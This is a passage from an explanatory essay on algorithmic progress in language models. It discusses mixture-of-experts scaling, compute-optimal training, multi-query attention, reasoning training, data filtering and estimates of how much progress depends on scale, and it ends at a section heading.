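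In a test with 256 experts, the busiest expert received 17.8 times the average load without either penalty and 1.14 times with both. In the example above, where a batch of 1,024 tokens gives each expert 32 on average, an expert with 17.8 times that load would have to process 570 while the chips that hold the others waited. Perplexity, the exponential of the loss, was also worse without the penalties, at 39.8 compared with 35.6 with both. Any combination that included at least one penalty worked about equally well, so the penalties did not need careful tuning.

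### The runs of 2017

Shazeer and colleagues put one such layer between two LSTM layers and trained the model on 829 million words of news. They trained every model for ten passes over the data. The compute figures in the table come from their training times, numbers of GPUs and measured speeds. The parameter counts leave out the input and output layers.

| Model | Parameters | Compute (FLOP) | Perplexity |
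|---|---|---|---|
| Best earlier LSTM | 151 million | 7.4 × 10^18 | 34.7 |
| Mixture of experts, low budget | 4.3 billion | 6.4 × 10^17 | 34.1 |
| Mixture of experts, medium budget | 4.3 billion | 2.4 × 10^18 | 31.3 |
| Mixture of experts, high budget | 4.4 billion | 8.4 × 10^18 | 28.0 |

The low-compute model slightly beat the best published result with about a twelfth of the compute. One H100 at 40% utilisation could do its training arithmetic in under half an hour. As with the Transformer, the baseline was another team's published score, so some of the factor of 12 may come from other differences between the models.

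The low-budget model had 4,096 experts and a perplexity of about 34, which was 24% lower than the roughly 45 of dense models with the same compute per token. The 256-expert model from the load-balancing test reached 35.6 with roughly the same compute per token, so it had most of the benefit with far fewer experts. Its experts take up about 1 GB at four bytes per parameter. The low-budget run took 240 GPU-hours, so a single K40, the GPU the team used, could have trained the 256-expert model in about ten days if the rest of the model had also fit in memory.

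### What had changed since 1991

Jacobs, Jordan, Nowlan and Hinton introduced mixtures of experts in 1991 and tested them on distinguishing vowels. Their mixture was the whole model, and its gate gave every expert some weight, so every expert had to run and the design saved no compute. In 2013 Eigen, Ranzato and Sutskever placed two mixtures inside a deeper network and suggested in their conclusion that a sparse gate might save computation. The idea changed between 1991 and 2017, but the crucial step, the sparse gate, was in print just over three years before anyone made it work at scale.

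Shazeer and colleagues mostly blame hardware and data for the delay. GPUs are much faster at arithmetic than at branching, and they need large batches to run efficiently. When each token goes to k of n experts, each expert receives only about kb/n tokens from a batch of b. Earlier work on switching parts of a network on and off had used image datasets of at most 600,000 examples, which Shazeer and colleagues considered far too few to train millions of extra parameters, let alone billions.

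Their own results support the point about data. On the 829-million-word collection, adding parameters beyond about 1 billion helped less and less. On 100 billion words, perplexity kept improving up to 68 billion parameters, where it was 39% below that of a dense model with equal compute per token. The largest model, with 137 billion parameters, was worse than the one with 68 billion, possibly because its gate was too sparse.

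Computers in 1991 were clearly too slow for the 2017 experiments. A workstation of the time, running at perhaps 10 million operations per second, would have needed about 2,000 years for the low-budget run. By the end of 2013, though, both the K40 and the news collection existed. Missing techniques may explain some of the delay after that, since the 2017 model also used residual connections, which date from 2015. But a small team could probably have shown the benefit of sparse experts a year or more before Google did, if it had thought to test them on a large body of text instead of images.

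### Switch Transformer and DeepSeekMoE

In 2021 Fedus, Zoph and Shazeer used the layer in a trillion-parameter Transformer. Their Switch Transformer sends each token to a single expert, which simplifies the layer and reduces communication between chips. Shazeer and colleagues had conjectured in 2017 that the gate needed at least two active experts to learn. Their gate applied a softmax only to the scores of the chosen experts. With one expert, that softmax always gives 1, so training can't adjust the gate. The Switch Transformer applies the softmax to all the scores before choosing an expert, so the gate can still learn.

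DeepSeekMoE (2024) splits the experts into smaller ones, activates more of them per token, and adds shared experts that process every token. Its 16-billion-parameter model uses 2.8 billion parameters per token and performs about as well as a dense 7-billion-parameter model. Barnett counts 1.19 × 10^23 FLOP for the paper's experiments, nearly 200,000 times the compute of the low-budget run of 2017, but the scaling studies below measured a gain from smaller experts with far less compute than DeepSeekMoE used. A later method that balances the load across experts without an extra loss term took 2.76 × 10^21 FLOP by the same count.

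### The prediction that the benefit would vanish

By early 2022 there was evidence that the advantage over dense models shrank with size. A team at Meta led by Artetxe had found the gap narrowing, and Clark, de las Casas and colleagues (2022), in *Unified Scaling Laws for Routed Language Models*, put numbers on the trend. They trained 168 models with three kinds of gate and up to 512 experts. Leaving out a correction for very small and very large numbers of experts, their law is

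log L = a log N + b log E + c log N log E + d

where L is the loss, N the number of parameters that one token uses and E the number of experts. The benefit of extra experts depends on b + c log N. For their best gate, b is −0.108 and c is 0.009, so doubling the number of experts lowers the loss by about 3% in a model with 15 million active parameters but by only 1.8% in one with 1.3 billion. The benefit reaches zero when log N = −b/c. Clark and colleagues calculated this cutoff as 937 billion active parameters for the best gate and about 85 billion for the other two.

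No model in the study came near the cutoff, and experts helped at every size the team tried. The cutoff is very sensitive to c. Values of 0.0085 and 0.0095 both round to about 0.009, but they give cutoffs of about 5 trillion and 230 billion parameters, respectively. Clark and colleagues warned that the cutoff depended heavily on the amount of training text and should rise with more text.

They had trained every model on the same 130 billion tokens. That is nearly 9,000 tokens per parameter for a model with 15 million active parameters, 100 for one with 1.3 billion, and 0.14 for one with 937 billion. Nobody would train a model of that size on so little text. Too little text also seems likely to hurt experts more than dense layers, because each expert learns only from the tokens it receives, which is 1 in 32 if 2 of 64 experts are active and the load is even.

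Krajewski, Ludziejewski and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Fine-Grained Mixture of Experts*, repeated the analysis without these restrictions. They varied the training text from 16 to 130 billion tokens and also varied the size of the experts, which Clark and colleagues had kept equal to an ordinary feed-forward layer. They call the ratio of the ordinary layer's width to an expert's width the granularity, G. A layer with G = 4 has four times as many experts, each a quarter as wide, and sends each token to four times as many of them. More than 100 runs gave

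L = 0.47 + (2.1 / G^0.58 + 18.1) / N^0.115 + 30.8 / D^0.147

with N now the total number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. For dense models they found

L = 0.47 + 16.3 / N^0.126 + 26.7 / D^0.127

Under these laws, when each design uses its best balance of model size and amount of training text, the advantage of mixtures of experts grows with compute, which is the opposite of the earlier prediction. Krajewski and colleagues attribute the earlier result mainly to the fixed training length. They argue that if a model keeps growing while the amount of text stays the same, both designs end up badly undertrained and the dense one performs better.

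That explanation is plausible, but their own fitted laws do not support it. For a trillion active parameters, 64 experts and 130 billion tokens, the laws still predict a lower loss for the mixture of experts (about 1.7) than for the dense model (2.0). This may be because laws of this form treat size and text as separate contributions to the loss, and so can't describe what happens when experts get too little text. The new measurements are therefore stronger evidence against the 2022 prediction than the explanation of what went wrong.

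### Estimates of the gain at different scales

Tian, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Greater Leverage*, trained more than 300 models at Ant Group to measure the compute-equivalent gain. Their starting design has 64 experts, 2 of them active, plus one shared expert. They varied one feature at a time at budgets of up to 3 × 10^20 FLOP, fitting learning rates and batch sizes separately for each type of model. At high compute, mixtures of experts do best with much larger batches and slightly lower learning rates than dense models, so using the dense models' settings for both would have made the gain look smaller as the models grew.

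The gain increased as the share of active experts fell, down to 0.8%. For any given design, it also increased with compute. The table shows what their fitted formula implies for a design with 3.1% of its experts active, alongside other estimates.

| Estimate | 10^18 FLOP | 10^20 FLOP | 10^22 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
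| Tian and colleagues | 2.9 | 4.6 | 7.2 | – |
| Krajewski and colleagues | – | 20 | – | over 40 |

The figure of 2 is the weakest, because the paper took it from the literature for its overall accounting and did not measure it. Forethought argues that it is too low and should not be treated as constant. The figure for 10^25 FLOP is also weak, because it relies on extrapolating compute by a factor of more than 100,000. The largest models in that study had 3.7 billion total parameters, so by the counting rule no run used more than about 7 × 10^19 FLOP.

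The estimate of about 7 has the best support, because Tian and colleagues tested it outside the range they had fitted. They trained a mixture-of-experts model with 17.5 billion parameters, 0.85 billion of them active, and a dense model with 6.1 billion, each on the same trillion tokens. The mixture-of-experts model used about a seventh of the compute per token and had a slightly lower final loss and slightly better benchmark results. This is only one pair of models, and training both on the same amount of text is not quite the same as giving each design its best combination of model size and text. Still, a gain well above 2 at this scale seems likely.

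The estimates at 10^20 FLOP differ by a factor of more than four, which random variation between runs is unlikely to explain. The strength of the dense baseline, the assumed loss floor and the choice of experts could all contribute. The estimates differ in how fast the gain grows, but even a gain of 2.9, the lower estimate at 10^18 FLOP, would be easy to see in a small experiment.

Theory has not settled that question either. *Generalization and Scaling Laws for Mixture-of-Experts Transformers* (2026) identifies conditions under which extra experts mainly change the constants in a scaling law rather than the exponents, so the gain would grow little or not at all. It also cites a 2025 study in which fine-grained experts still matched or beat dense models beyond 50 billion parameters, using the same active compute or less. *Towards a Comprehensive Scaling Law of Mixture-of-Experts* (2025) compares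 five earlier laws, of which only Clark and colleagues' leaves out the amount of training data.

### Equal parameters, compute and data

The gains above were measured at equal compute, with the mixture of experts allowed many more parameters. That is fair if memory is plentiful, but a model has to keep all its experts in memory even though each token uses only a few. *Mixture-of-Experts Can Surpass Dense LLMs Under Strictly Equal Resource* (Li, Xuyang and colleagues, 2025) uses a harder test, comparing mixture-of-experts and dense models with the same total parameters, training compute and data.

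With 2 billion parameters and 9.1 × 10^20 FLOP, the best mixture of experts used about 20% of its parameters per token. Its error was 0.0064 bits per character lower than that of a dense model with equal compute and 0.0049 higher than that of a dense model with 1.8 times as much. Interpolating between the two gives a compute-equivalent gain of about 1.4. About 20% was also best at 7 billion parameters. This is consistent with Tian and colleagues' finding that fewer active experts are always better, because they held compute per token fixed and let total parameters grow.

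At equal compute, the mixture of experts trained on 4.6 times as many tokens as the dense model because it used less compute per token. To equalise the data as well, Li and colleagues trained the mixture of experts on several passes over the dense model's smaller dataset, and it still had the lower error. The benchmark evidence is less clear because the main comparison is with a 7-billion-parameter dense model that had 1.9 times the compute. Of 16 listed benchmarks, the mixture of experts did better on 12 with fresh data but only 4 with reused data.

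### Memory and communication

FLOP counts also leave out the time that chips spend exchanging tokens. When the experts sit on different chips, each token's vector must be sent to its experts and back. Shazeer and colleagues point out that the computation an expert does per number sent or received is proportional to the width of its hidden layer, and that a GPU can calculate thousands of times faster than it can communicate. Narrow experts therefore leave chips idle. Most of the 2017 mixture-of-experts models with little compute per token ran at 0.74 to 0.90 trillion operations per second on each GPU, compared with 1.07 to 1.29 trillion for dense models, so they saved proportionally less time than FLOP. The high-budget model, which had larger experts, ran at 1.56 trillion.

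More chips can solve the problem of small batches. If d chips each process a batch of b tokens and pool the tokens for each expert, every expert receives about kbd/n tokens. In the example with 64 experts, 16 chips raise the average from 32 tokens to 512. A laboratory with one chip can measure how much experts lower the loss, but it can't find out how fast the layer would run on a large cluster. One chip also could not hold the largest 2017 model, whose 137 billion parameters take about 550 GB at four bytes each, nearly seven times the memory of an H100.

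Small models can also make fine-grained experts look worse than they are. The gate computes a score for every expert, so its computation grows with the number of experts. By Krajewski and colleagues' formula, in a model with 64 times the feed-forward parameters of a dense layer and a granularity of 16, the gate has about a third as many parameters as the rest of the active network at a width of 256, but only about 2% as many at a width of 4,096. In one of their small models, a granularity of 8 gave the best loss for a given training time, and 16 was already too slow. Under their scaling law, the best granularity for larger compute budgets is 32 or 64.

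## Innovations that small experiments missed or misjudged

Small experiments could have revealed most of the innovations described so far. In the four cases below, they led researchers to a wrong conclusion, or the obvious test would have shown no benefit. The size of the runs was the cause in only some of these cases.

### Dividing compute between parameters and data

A developer with a fixed amount of compute can train a larger model on less text or a smaller one on more. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, Kaplan and colleagues concluded that the best model size grows as compute to the power 0.73, so a developer with ten times the compute should use about 5.5 times as many parameters but only 1.8 times as much text. Developers largely followed this advice. GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens, and Microsoft and Nvidia's Megatron-Turing NLG has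 530 billion parameters and was trained on 270 billion tokens.

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, reached a different answer after training more than 400 models with 70 million to 16 billion parameters. In one of their three analyses, they chose nine compute budgets from 6 × 10^18 to 3 × 10^21 FLOP, trained models of several sizes at each budget, and fitted a parabola to the losses to find the best size. The best size grew as compute to the power 0.49, and the other two analyses gave exponents of 0.50 and 0.46. Parameters and training text should therefore grow in about equal proportion, with roughly 20 tokens per parameter.

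To test this, DeepMind trained Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. This took the same compute as its earlier model Gopher, which had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens. Chinchilla clearly beat Gopher on a large range of tasks. The 400 smaller runs probably took very roughly 10^23 FLOP in total, assuming an average of 2.5 × 10^20 FLOP per run, which is well within the range of the nine budgets.

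Hoffmann and colleagues blamed the earlier error mainly on the learning-rate schedule. Kaplan's team had planned every run to lower the learning rate over 130 billion tokens, then used losses from partway through as the results of shorter runs. A run planned to be short would have lowered its learning rate sooner and reached a lower loss. The 2026 survey *Agentic Large Language Models* still gives a similar explanation.

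Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024), in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, tested that explanation by reproducing the 2020 result and then correcting one thing at a time. Their 16 model sizes ranged from 5 million to 901 million parameters, and their budgets from 1.25 × 10^16 to 2.6 × 10^19 FLOP. These are the results on one of their two datasets:

| Method | Exponent for the best model size |
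|---|---|
| Reproduction of the 2020 method | 0.84 |
| Also counting the output layer's computation | 0.71 |
| Also shortening the warm-up | 0.60 |
| Also matching the learning-rate decay to each run | 0.57 |
| Tuning the optimizer for each model size, with no decay | 0.50 |

(The 0.84 corresponds to Kaplan's uncorrected figure of 0.88. The better-known 0.73 includes a correction for batch size.)

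The output layer turns the network's last vector into a score for every token in the vocabulary. Leaving this layer out of the count understates the computation by about 10% in the largest of these models but by about 90% in the smallest.

Kaplan's team fixed the warm-up, the period at the start of training when the learning rate rises, at 3,000 steps, or about 1.6 billion tokens. At 20 tokens per parameter, a 5-million-parameter model should train on only 100 million tokens, so it would finish training a sixteenth of the way through the warm-up. Small models needed far more text than that just to complete the warm-up, which made the best amount of text seem to grow slowly with compute and the best model size quickly. The fixed batch size of about 524,000 tokens also hurt small models, since 100 million tokens allow only about 190 updates.

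Hoffmann and colleagues had the right scaling law, but they were mostly wrong about why the old one failed. They attributed the failure to learning-rate decay, which made little difference.

Even smaller runs can recover the right exponent. Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, focused on the embeddings, the parameters that turn tokens into vectors, which Kaplan's team had left out. For the models in the Chinchilla study, they fitted

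total parameters ≈ N + 47,491 × N^(1/3)

where N is the number of parameters without embeddings. If N grows from 1 million to 10 million, the total grows only from about 5.7 million to 20 million, a factor of 3.5. Suppose that the right amount of text grows by 3.5 as well. Someone who leaves out the embeddings sees a tenfold larger model and 35 times the compute, and calculates an exponent of log 10 / log 35, or about 0.65, although the true one is 0.5. Treating embeddings as free also changes which model looks best at a given budget. With both effects included, Pearce and Song got 0.74 to 0.78 from Chinchilla's own scaling law.

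They then trained five models with 0.8 to 4.6 million parameters. The exponent was 0.49 when they counted all parameters and 0.74 when they left out the embeddings. By the counting rule, these runs, with four learning rates for each model, took about 1.3 × 10^17 FLOP, just over a quarter of AlexNet's training compute. With one learning rate for all five models, the exponent was 0.58, so tuning affected the result here too. Five tiny models trained on 16-token passages would be weak evidence alone, but their results agree with those of the larger study.

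Small runs give the right answer if researchers analyse them properly. Porian and colleagues used runs of at most 2.6 × 10^19 FLOP each to predict the best model size for Chinchilla's compute, which was about 23,000 times as much. Their prediction was within 15% of Chinchilla's actual size. The final scaling experiment and the tuning together took 3.6 × 10^20 FLOP, or about ten days on one H100 at 40% utilisation.

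But both 2024 teams knew what answer to expect, unlike a researcher in 2020. Porian and colleagues even tuned their settings on runs of 20 tokens per parameter, though they argue that this had little effect. In their reproduction of the 2020 method, the inflated losses and understated compute nearly cancelled out, so the curve of best loss against compute looked almost the same as the corrected one and gave little sign of a problem. A better clue was in the 2020 paper's plots, where the best number of training steps was often close to or below the length of the warm-up.

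These mistakes would have done less harm in larger runs. As models grow, the output layer becomes a negligible share of the computation, a fixed warm-up becomes a small share of training, and the loss depends less on exact settings. Small experiments could still find the right rule, but they required more care than large ones.

Comparing the two recipes directly in small models would not have helped much, because they give nearly the same loss around 10^18 FLOP. At 10^21 FLOP, Hoffmann and colleagues found that theirs had a clear advantage. They also questioned the fixed amount of text in Clark's study of mixtures of experts, as Krajewski and colleagues later did.

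Later work mostly supports the Chinchilla rule. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues, 2025) deliberately introduced errors into the parameter counts and found that the main results survived sizable ones. The results were most sensitive to additive or systematic errors, and leaving out the embeddings seems to be an error of that kind. Kaplan's formula may also be part of the problem. *Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation* (2026) fitted both formulas to models with a single ratio of tokens to parameters, then predicted losses at other ratios. The average R², where 1 is a perfect fit, was 0.50 for Kaplan's formula and 0.78 for Chinchilla's.

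### Multi-query attention

The ratio of 20 tokens per parameter gives the lowest loss for a fixed amount of training compute, without counting the compute needed to run the model afterwards. Developers who expect heavy use often train a smaller model on much more text, because a smaller model takes less compute to run. The benefit of multi-query attention also comes almost entirely after training.

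When a Transformer generates text, each new token attends to all the earlier ones. The model therefore stores the keys and values of every earlier token and reads them from memory at each step. Chips do arithmetic much faster than they read memory, so the reading can take most of the time. *Fast Transformer Decoding* (Shazeer, 2019) proposed multi-query attention, in which all the heads in a layer keep separate queries but share one set of keys and values. With 8 heads of 128 numbers each, a layer stores 2,048 numbers per token under ordinary attention and 256 under multi-query attention.

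He tested this on English–German translation with models of 211 million parameters. He widened the feed-forward layers of the multi-query model to give it as many parameters as the baseline. By the counting rule, each run took about 4 × 10^18 FLOP, which would take one H100 about three hours at 40% utilisation.

| Measure | Ordinary attention | Multi-query attention |
|---|---|---|
| Training time per token (microseconds) | 13.2 | 13.0 |
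| Loss on development data | 1.424 | 1.439 |
| BLEU on test data | 28.4 | 28.5 |
| Decoder time per generated token (microseconds) | 46 | 3.8 |

In the small model, generation was 12 times as fast, but the loss was slightly higher and training was not usefully faster. A researcher who looked only at training would probably have dropped the idea.

In *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, Josephson (2025) presents multi-query attention as an innovation that needs scale. He writes that its benefits were not immediately apparent because researchers first tested it mainly on small models, and he gives it a compute-equivalent gain of 1 in training. The gain of 1 seems right, but measuring only training hid the benefit, and Shazeer's timings contradict the claim that small models did.

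There is a version of the test that would have failed even with generation included. Shazeer calculates how much memory a chip must read per arithmetic operation. Ignoring constant factors, this is

ordinary attention: n/d + 1/b

multi-query attention: n/(d × h) + 1/d + 1/b

for n tokens, width d, h heads and a batch of b texts. In his test n was 128, d was 1,024, h was 8, and each processor core handled 128 texts at once. The formulas give about 0.13 and 0.02, a large difference. If he had generated one text at a time, they would have given about 1.13 and 1.02, because the chip would have spent most of its time reading the model's parameters. A small laboratory that timed single short sentences might therefore have seen almost no benefit.

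The memory savings from multi-query attention matter more in large models that process long documents. For a text of 100,000 tokens, a model with 80 layers, each with 64 heads of 128 numbers, stores about 260 GB of keys and values with ordinary attention at two bytes per number. That is more than three H100s can hold. Multi-query attention reduces it to about 4 GB.

The slightly higher loss in the small test was also informative. *GQA* (Ainslie, Lee-Thorp et al., 2023) introduced a compromise, grouped-query attention, in which each group of heads shares keys and values. It came close to ordinary attention in quality and to multi-query attention in speed. The paper also showed that developers can convert an existing model with about 5% of its original pretraining compute, so they can test the idea on a large model without training one from scratch.

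### Reasoning

In chain-of-thought prompting, a user asks a language model to write out intermediate steps before its answer. *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2022) found that this helped only models with around 100 billion parameters or more. Smaller models wrote fluent but illogical steps and often did worse than when they answered directly. Someone who tested only small models would have concluded that the method was harmful.

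The experiment took little compute, though, because the large models already existed. Running a model takes about two operations per parameter for each token, so running a 100-billion-parameter model on 1,000 problems with 500 tokens each would take about 10^17 FLOP, less than a quarter of AlexNet's training compute.

Reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, described earlier, goes further by training the model to reason. DeepSeek-R1, released in January 2025, is the best-known open example. DeepSeek's version compares each attempt's score with the average for the same problem, so the model learns nothing from a problem if every attempt fails.

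Suppose the model makes 16 attempts per problem. The table shows how often those attempts include both right and wrong answers, which the model needs in order to learn.

| Chance that one attempt succeeds | Share of problems with mixed results |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.6% |
| 1% | 15% |
| 10% | 81% |

Training needs about 50 times as many problems at the lowest success rate as at the highest to get the same number of useful ones. But the success rate depends on both the model and the difficulty of the problems, so an experimenter with a small model can choose easier problems and may still see the method work.

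TinyZero, a small replication of DeepSeek's approach from early 2025, used a number puzzle. A model with 3 billion parameters learned to search for solutions and check them, while one with 0.5 billion did not. Models of the same size can also respond differently to the same training. In *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025) gave two 3-billion-parameter models the same reinforcement learning on a similar puzzle, and Qwen improved far more than Llama. Llama caught up when it was first trained on examples of habits such as checking and backtracking, even if the answers in those examples were wrong. A failed experiment with one small model may therefore reflect that model's earlier training more than the method.

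Small models can also learn to reason from a larger model's written solutions, a method often called distillation. Epoch AI lists results for Qwen models distilled from R1. R1 itself scored 79.8% on AIME, a mathematics competition.

| Parameters of the distilled model | AIME score |
|---|---|
| 32 billion | 72.6% |
| 14 billion | 69.7% |
| 7 billion | 55.5% |
| 1.5 billion | 28.9% |

A model with 1.5 billion parameters can therefore make some use of long reasoning, which suggests that the 100-billion threshold of 2022 reflected how models were trained at the time as well as their size. This does not show that reinforcement learning works equally well in small models, because the result depended on first training R1, which Epoch AI estimates took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP.

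It is still unclear how the gain from reinforcement learning changes with compute. Forethought cites several reports that, with longer training, small models plateau at a lower level than larger ones, but notes that nobody has a clean curve of compute-equivalent gain against FLOP like those for pretraining. Reinforcement learning comes after several other stages of training, any of which could affect the result. Its main value may also lie in helping models with unfamiliar kinds of problem, and there is no agreed way to measure that. The small replications are therefore weak evidence for any general rule.

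### Data filtering

Most text from the open web is low quality, so developers usually filter it before training. Filtering clearly helps in small experiments, but *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto, 2026) argues that with enough compute, it is best not to filter at all.

They trained models with 15 million to 7 billion parameters on random samples of Common Crawl, a huge public collection of web pages. The samples ranged from 670 million to 10 billion tokens. For the smallest sample, they compared the unfiltered text with five filtered versions, which kept between 2.1% and 50.4% of it. They let every model train for as many passes over its text as was useful.

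Of the six versions of the text, the unfiltered one gave the worst loss at low compute but the best for models with at least 330 million parameters and enough training steps. The 15-million-parameter model seemed unlikely ever to do better on unfiltered text than on four of the five filtered versions. A team that chose its data with a model of that size would therefore keep a filter that hurts larger models trained for longer on the same sample.

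The likely reason is that filtering also discards useful information. A small model has no capacity to spare for low-quality text, and in a short run every poor page takes the place of a better one. A large model that has already trained on the good pages many times gains more from new text, even poor text. Mohri and colleagues tested this by adding documents with their words in random order. A 330-million-parameter model eventually benefited from additions up to several times the size of the original sample, perhaps because shuffled documents still show which words occur together.

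They also give a simple mathematical model in which a network must learn several unrelated tasks, each taking up one unit of capacity. Junk tasks can crowd out useful ones when the network has fewer units than tasks, but they do no harm when it has enough.

The reversal did not take much compute to find. The next table shows how long a 1-billion-parameter model had to train on unfiltered text to beat its best result from training on text filtered with RefinedWeb, which keeps 13% of the text.

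| Unfiltered sample (tokens) | Passes needed | Compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| 670 million | about 1 | 4 × 10^18 |
| 2 billion | about 3 | 4 × 10^19 |
| 10 billion | about 10 | 6 × 10^20 |

One H100 could do the smallest of these runs in about three hours. Small experiments usually miss the effect because they shrink the model and the training run but leave the supply of text practically unlimited. The filtered text never runs out, so discarding the rest does no harm. Mohri and colleagues also shrank the supply, so their small runs resembled a future large run that has used up the good text.

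It is much less certain that filtering will hurt frontier models. The compute needed to reach the crossing point rises steeply with the amount of text, and the extrapolated crossing point for a version of Common Crawl with 240 trillion tokens is near 10^30 FLOP. That is about 2,000 times the compute of the largest training run cited and roughly a billion times that of the last run in the table. Two ways of extrapolating gave similar answers, but both rely on the same small experiments. The comparison with larger samples also covers only RefinedWeb, and a better filter might keep its advantage for longer.

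Mohri and colleagues themselves expect filtering to remain important as long as compute is the main constraint. They tested only dense Transformers and did no post-training, and they expect text with many false statements to harm models of any size. For now, the small-scale results in favour of filtering probably still apply to the largest models.

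## How much of past progress came from gains that grow with compute

Forecasts of AI progress usually combine all innovations into a single rate, the yearly fall in the compute needed to reach a given loss. If most of that fall came from gains that grow with compute, much of what people call algorithmic progress was a by-product of larger training runs. Some writers go further and infer that finding the innovations also required large runs.

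### The estimate of 22,000

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, gathered test results from 2012 to 2023 for more than 200 language models. They fitted a scaling law in which the same parameters N and training tokens D go further each year:

loss = (A / N^α) × e^(−a(Y − Y₀)) + (B / D^β) × e^(−b(Y − Y₀))

Y is the year and Y₀ is a reference year. The ratio a/α is the yearly growth in how efficiently models use parameters, b/β is the corresponding growth for data, and their sum is the growth in "effective compute". In the preferred version, the compute needed to reach a given loss halves every 8.4 months, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months.

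The well-known figure of 22,000 comes from extending the trend from 2014 to 2023. Ho and colleagues call this extrapolation naive, and they never observed a gain of even 10,000 in their data. Compounding also makes the total very uncertain. Nine years of halving every 8.4 months gives about 7,400 (they got 22,000 from a slightly shorter halving time, pooled from ten versions of the model), while the ends of the confidence interval give about 190 and 17 million.

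Their estimate for the Transformer alone is 7.2, with an interval of 3.3 to 45.7. They seem to have taken the gain of about 60 mentioned earlier from Hernandez and Brown, who compared two translation systems. They also tried versions of the law in which the exponents change over time, and these fitted almost as well. The historical data therefore can't show whether progress came from a steady flow of new methods or from a few methods whose gains grow with compute.

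Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, raises a different problem. The fitted law gives every developer in a given year equally good methods. In reality some have better methods than others, and they choose how much compute to use after seeing how well their methods work, perhaps in smaller experiments. If we keep only the data term, the true relationship is

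log loss = log B − β log D − b(Y − Y₀) − βε

where ε measures how far a developer's methods are ahead of the average for that year. Suppose that developers with better methods need less data to win, so ε is high where D is low. The fit then underestimates β, and the rate of progress b/β comes out too high. If the developers with the best methods also have the most data, the error goes the other way. Whitfill considers both plausible.

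As a rough indication of size, he notes that controlled experiments put β at about 0.37, while Ho and colleagues got about 0.04. That would make their growth rate about nine times too high, though he stresses that the two figures could differ for many other reasons. Dividing the growth rate by nine reduces the total gain from 22,000-fold to its ninth root, about 3-fold. So small a gain is hard to believe, since the experiments below found a larger one from the Transformer even in tiny models. But Ho accepts in Epoch AI's newsletter that the objection could be devastating. He still thinks progress is several-fold a year, because different methods of estimating it give results in that range.

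### One change at a time

Experiments avoid this bias because the researchers decide how much compute each method gets. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach and colleagues replaced one component at a time in a modern Transformer with 3.6 million parameters and measured how much more compute the model then needed to reach a loss of 5.3. Training such a model takes about 1.6 × 10^15 FLOP by the counting rule.

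| Change | Compute-equivalent gain |
|---|---|
| RMSNorm before each block instead of after it | 1.87 |
| AdamW instead of SGD | 1.67 |
| Rotary instead of sinusoidal position encoding | 1.44 |
| SwiGLU instead of GeLU in the feed-forward layers | 1.17 |
| RMSNorm instead of layer normalization, both before the block | 1.09 |
| Newer learning-rate schedules | under 1.05 |

(Rotary encoding marks word order by rotating queries and keys through angles that depend on their positions. The 2017 Transformer used the sinusoidal kind.)

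These gains do not multiply. If they did, the modern Transformer would have a gain of 21.7 over the LSTM, but Gundlach and colleagues measured 7.9. Removing one component from a modern network (an ablation) may hurt performance more than adding it originally helped. The researchers compare an ablation to putting a Model T engine in a modern car, where it would run worse than in a Model T because the other parts no longer suit it.

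Their curve fitting may exaggerate the shortfall, though. Four changes separate the modern Transformer from the 2017-style version, and multiplying their separate gains predicts a combined gain of 3.55. The fitted scaling curves give only 1.33, but the individual training curves give 2.7.

Including rough figures from other studies for mixture-of-experts layers (2×), better datasets (3×) and better tokenizers (1.6×) brings the small-scale total to about 76×, which is still 290 times smaller than 22,000×.

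### What the extrapolation adds

Gundlach and colleagues explain most of the difference by extending their scaling curves to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, their figure for the compute used in a frontier training run in 2023. The contributions multiply, so the table gives each one's share of the logarithm of the total.

| Source | Gain | Share |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to a Transformer that follows Kaplan's rule for model size | 352 | 72% |
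| Kaplan's rule to Chinchilla's | 3.7 | 16% |
| Scale-invariant changes | 2.6 | 12% |
| Total | 3,360 | 100% |

The two scale-dependent changes make up 88% of the logarithmic gain. The experiments measured only their combined effect, a factor of about 1,300, and the researchers split it by calculating how much compute Kaplan's rule would have wasted. Most of the remaining factor of 2.6 seems to come from the assumed factor of 2 for mixture-of-experts layers. If the gain from those layers is closer to the factor of 7 that Tian and colleagues found at this scale, the total rises to about 12,000 and the scale-dependent share to about 97%. However, the best mixture-of-experts designs in that comparison appeared after 2023.

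The total falls short of 22,000 by a factor of only 6.5, and better data and tokenizers could account for most of that gap. But the range around 22,000 is so wide that the agreement is weak confirmation.

The extrapolation is also fragile. The largest LSTM run used about 10^17 FLOP, so the curve for LSTMs has to hold for another five orders of magnitude. When Gundlach and colleagues changed the gap between the two architectures' exponents by 25% up or down, while holding the loss at 10^16 FLOP to its measured value, the total ranged from 485 to 35,860. When they instead kept the curve's coefficient fixed, which also changes the losses at sizes they had measured, the total ranged from 17 to 2.16 million.

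A 25% change in the gap is about 0.006. The statistical error on the LSTM's exponent is only 0.001, but studies of the same architecture can differ by more than 0.006. Porian and colleagues got exponents of 0.092 to 0.106 for Transformers, while Hoffmann and colleagues got 0.154 with different text and a different tokenizer. Scale-dependent changes still accounted for most of the progress in each of these tests, so that conclusion is more reliable than the estimate of total progress.

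At least one study, however, found little difference in the exponent between architectures. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* cites a 2022 comparison of translation models by Bansal and colleagues in which Transformers and LSTM–Transformer hybrids improved with more data at about the same rate. The hybrids also use attention, so this is weaker evidence than a comparison with pure LSTMs would be.

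### Why the measured rate depends on the old method

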